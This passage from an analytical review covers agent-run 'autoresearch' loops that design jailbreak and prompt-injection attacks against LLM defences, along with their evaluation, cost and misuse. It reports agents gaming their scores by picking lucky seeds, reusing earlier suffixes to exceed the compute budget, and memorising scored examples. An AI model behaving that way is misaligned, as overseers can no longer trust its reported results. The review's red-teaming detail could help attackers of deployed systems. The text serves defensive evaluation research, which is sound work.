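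The test itself may have changed. The main results give a 75% success rate on GPT-OSS-Safeguard for v53, an agent-designed method, but an appendix still gives 40%. The paper also gives two figures for v53's loss during development, 0.30 and 1.203. If v53 is the same program in both places, something about the evaluation nearly doubled its success rate, and probably raised the rates of the existing attacks too. Better tuning of the existing attacks alone wouldn't raise v53's rate. But the figures might belong to different programs with the same name, and the results on Meta-SecAlign provide no further evidence because the agent's attack already had a 100% success rate there.

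Agents quadrupled the success rate on GPT-OSS-Safeguard according to the March version, but raised it by about 70% according to the November version. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, from at least 30 to 32.5. On Meta-SecAlign, it shrank from 44 points to 18. The agents did better in both versions, so the main finding holds, but nobody can tell how large their advantage is without knowing how much effort went into the older attacks.

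A new attack looks strong when compared with poorly tuned older ones, just as a defence looks strong when tested with a weak attack. The new attack's inventor has little incentive to tune the older ones better. Panfilov and colleagues ask inventors to either compare new attacks with well-tuned versions of older ones or give both the same tuning.

By November, the best existing attack got nearly half of harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Defenders who relied on the March figures for existing attacks would have expected at most one in ten to get through.

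The 100% result on Meta-SecAlign is also open to doubt. It comes from v63, a method that was not among the best by loss during development. Panfilov and colleagues say they included v63 in their comparison on random targets because it did so well on Meta-SecAlign. If they tried many versions on that model and reported the best, the result favours the agent somewhat, although the best existing attack was also picked as the best of many.

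### Recombination, and what happens without the library

Panfilov and colleagues traced each successful algorithm back to its sources and found no fundamentally new ideas. The agents mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings. The v53 attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard merges two published algorithms and adds a schedule that makes larger changes early in the search and smaller ones later. The v63 attack adds a gradient-scaling method from another paper to ADC. It also sums the losses of parallel searches, whereas ADC averages them. With a fixed number of searches, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so some apparent changes to the algorithm are partly tuning.

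The agents relied heavily on the library that people had built. When Panfilov and colleagues gave them only GCG to start from, the results were much worse. The agents' training data presumably described many of the other attacks, but this was much less useful than working code they could copy and modify.

This fits what Tramèr and colleagues said about their own work in 2020, that they used known techniques and the skill lay in choosing and combining them. An agent that recombines a library is therefore doing much of what those experts did. This doesn't yet show that agents can replace the experts, who also worked out why each defence had resisted earlier attacks. The agents in *Claudini* mainly looked for a lower loss on a benchmark that others had set up.

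Panfilov and colleagues think their set-up may have discouraged originality. The agent had to run a complete attack each time, whereas a person might stop halfway, look at what was going wrong and test a small part of an idea. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

### Agents that game the score

Later in the run against GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which went through 189 versions of the attack, the agent began to lower the loss in ways that didn't improve the algorithm. Some versions searched for a lucky random starting point. Others started from the best suffix an earlier run had found.

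An agent can make an attack look much better than it is by choosing a favorable random seed. Suppose the attack's loss is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest loss among 100 seeds will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.75, below the mean. The agent can hard-code that seed and report a much better attack, although the seed is no better than any other on new targets.

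Starting a run from an old suffix evades the computing budget. If ten consecutive runs each start from the previous run's suffix, the tenth suffix has had ten times the permitted computation, although only one budget is recorded. A real attacker is free to do this, but it makes a comparison of algorithms under equal budgets meaningless.

Panfilov and colleagues marked these versions in their account of the run. Testing on new targets exposes most such tricks, because a suffix or seed that fits one target seldom fits another. Without those tests, the false gains would have been hard to tell from real ones.

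Agents differ in how readily they do this. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran two leading agents in identical loops on an unrelated task, processing recordings of Quran recitation, where a lower score was better. One agent kept its program general even when this worsened its score. The other made its score as low as it could, partly by memorising the examples it was scored on. Each agent behaved the same way in every run. The paper recommends that such loops always use held-out tests and prevent agents from passing information between runs, and warns that publishing only a score favours whichever agent is more willing to cheat.

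If the evaluator of a defence reports the agent's own development score, gaming that score makes the attack look stronger and the defence weaker than they are. If the evaluator reports the success rate on new cases, the defence will look more robust than it is, because the agent has wasted part of its budget on tricks that don't carry over.

### Automated loops as a minimum standard

Panfilov and colleagues argue that every new defence should at least withstand an attack by an autoresearch loop, and that robustness claims for a defence that fails this test are not credible. The second claim is hard to dispute, because a working attack proves a weakness regardless of who or what designed it.

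Surviving the loop proves much less, because the agent may have got stuck, gamed its score or started from an unsuitable library. Designers of randomised defences once treated the absence of five warning signs as proof that a test was sound, and people could easily treat a minimum standard as sufficient in the same way.

*Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, carefully applied the *Claudini* loop to its own defence, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. The agent could read the model's weights, the workings of the defence and every earlier result, but it could not change the random seed, the computing budget, the suffix length or the test for success. These limits closed the loopholes found in the earlier run. The agent developed 50 versions of the attack on six cases. The researchers used a separate set of 100 cases only once, after choosing the final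 version. They also kept the loss that guides the attack separate from the success test that supports their claims.

An attack needs to be more than automated, as *APEX* (2026) shows. The paper, which proposes a defence for agents, tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. AutoDojo did little better than the benchmark's original attacks, so the paper left it out of its adaptive tests. The paper rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that the defence is strong, and says that a broader evaluation would need attacks better suited to this setting. Under a rule that required only some automated attack, the result would have counted as a pass.

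One agent may also miss attacks that another would find. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, used three language models as attackers and let them adjust their approach over 15 rounds. Together they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. Requiring several different agents would therefore make a standard considerably stricter than requiring a longer run by a single agent, though it would also cost more.

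#### Cost

In *Claudini*, one GPT-5.5 run on random targets used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment. At that pace, a hundred experiments take about 32 hours, which is slightly longer than A3's slowest search, but the run doesn't need an expert to operate it. Panfilov and colleagues ran the agents on subscription accounts and give no price for the run. The token count also excludes the graphics processor time needed to carry out the attacks.

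Most research groups that can train a defence for a language model could probably afford this. The cost is harder to justify for someone who only wants to check a published defence, and large models make every experiment more expensive. An evaluator could save money by reusing an algorithm that a loop has already found. The attack on Meta-SecAlign used an algorithm that the agent had developed on other models, and only the suffixes were specific to the defence. But once designers know that algorithm, it becomes another static attack, and they can build defences that stop it in particular.

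#### White-box access

The loops in *Claudini* need the target's weights. Designers normally have these for their own defences, so the requirement matters less to them than to outsiders, unless the defence is added to a commercial model. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues ran four variants of GCG, which also need white-box access, against eight defences. *AutoDojo* objects that this requirement prevents the study from being extended into a benchmark that covers proprietary models and more realistic tasks.

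White-box tests can also exaggerate what an outsider could do. Panfilov and colleagues worked directly with tokens, and some of the sequences they found may turn into different tokens when written out as text and read back by the model. An attacker who plants text on a web page might therefore succeed less than 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Panfilov and colleagues also tested a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The defence is still clearly weak, because Nasr and colleagues had already broken it with ordinary text.

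Other loops don't use gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a single program that generates jailbreaks. A fixed test harness runs the program against several models, and three language models judge the answers. The agent sees which techniques worked on which model and the judges' reasons. Each change stays only if the score improves.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies autoresearch to agents that people already use, including Claude Code and Codex. The loop collected the weaknesses it found, and the researchers then froze the collection and made one attack on each new case. On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search. Part of that gap may come from the searches using different language models. When they all used the same model, the new method led on two of the three benchmarks and tied on the third. The rivals also differed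 greatly from one another, and on one benchmark three of them using the same language model succeeded 1.8%, 5.4% and 23.2% of the time.

Given these results, lack of access is a weak reason to skip automated testing. But they also mean that a standard would have to allow different loops for different defences. A loop that searches for suffixes would do little against a system like CaMeL, which fixes the agent's actions in advance.

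#### Misuse

Attackers can use the same loop that designers use to find weaknesses, and Panfilov and colleagues have released their code, including the agent's instructions. How much this helps an attacker depends on the target. Someone who wants harmful answers from a model with public weights can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so a better suffix adds little. Prompt injection is a greater concern because the attacker doesn't control the victim's copy of the model but can practise on an identical one.

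Loops that work on commercial products are riskier still, because they don't need access to the model's weights and they attack systems that people depend on. But keeping such tools private would mainly hinder designers and outside researchers who want to test defences, because a capable attacker can build a similar loop from a commercial coding agent and published attack code. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the loop and its success rates but give the working attacks to the developer first.
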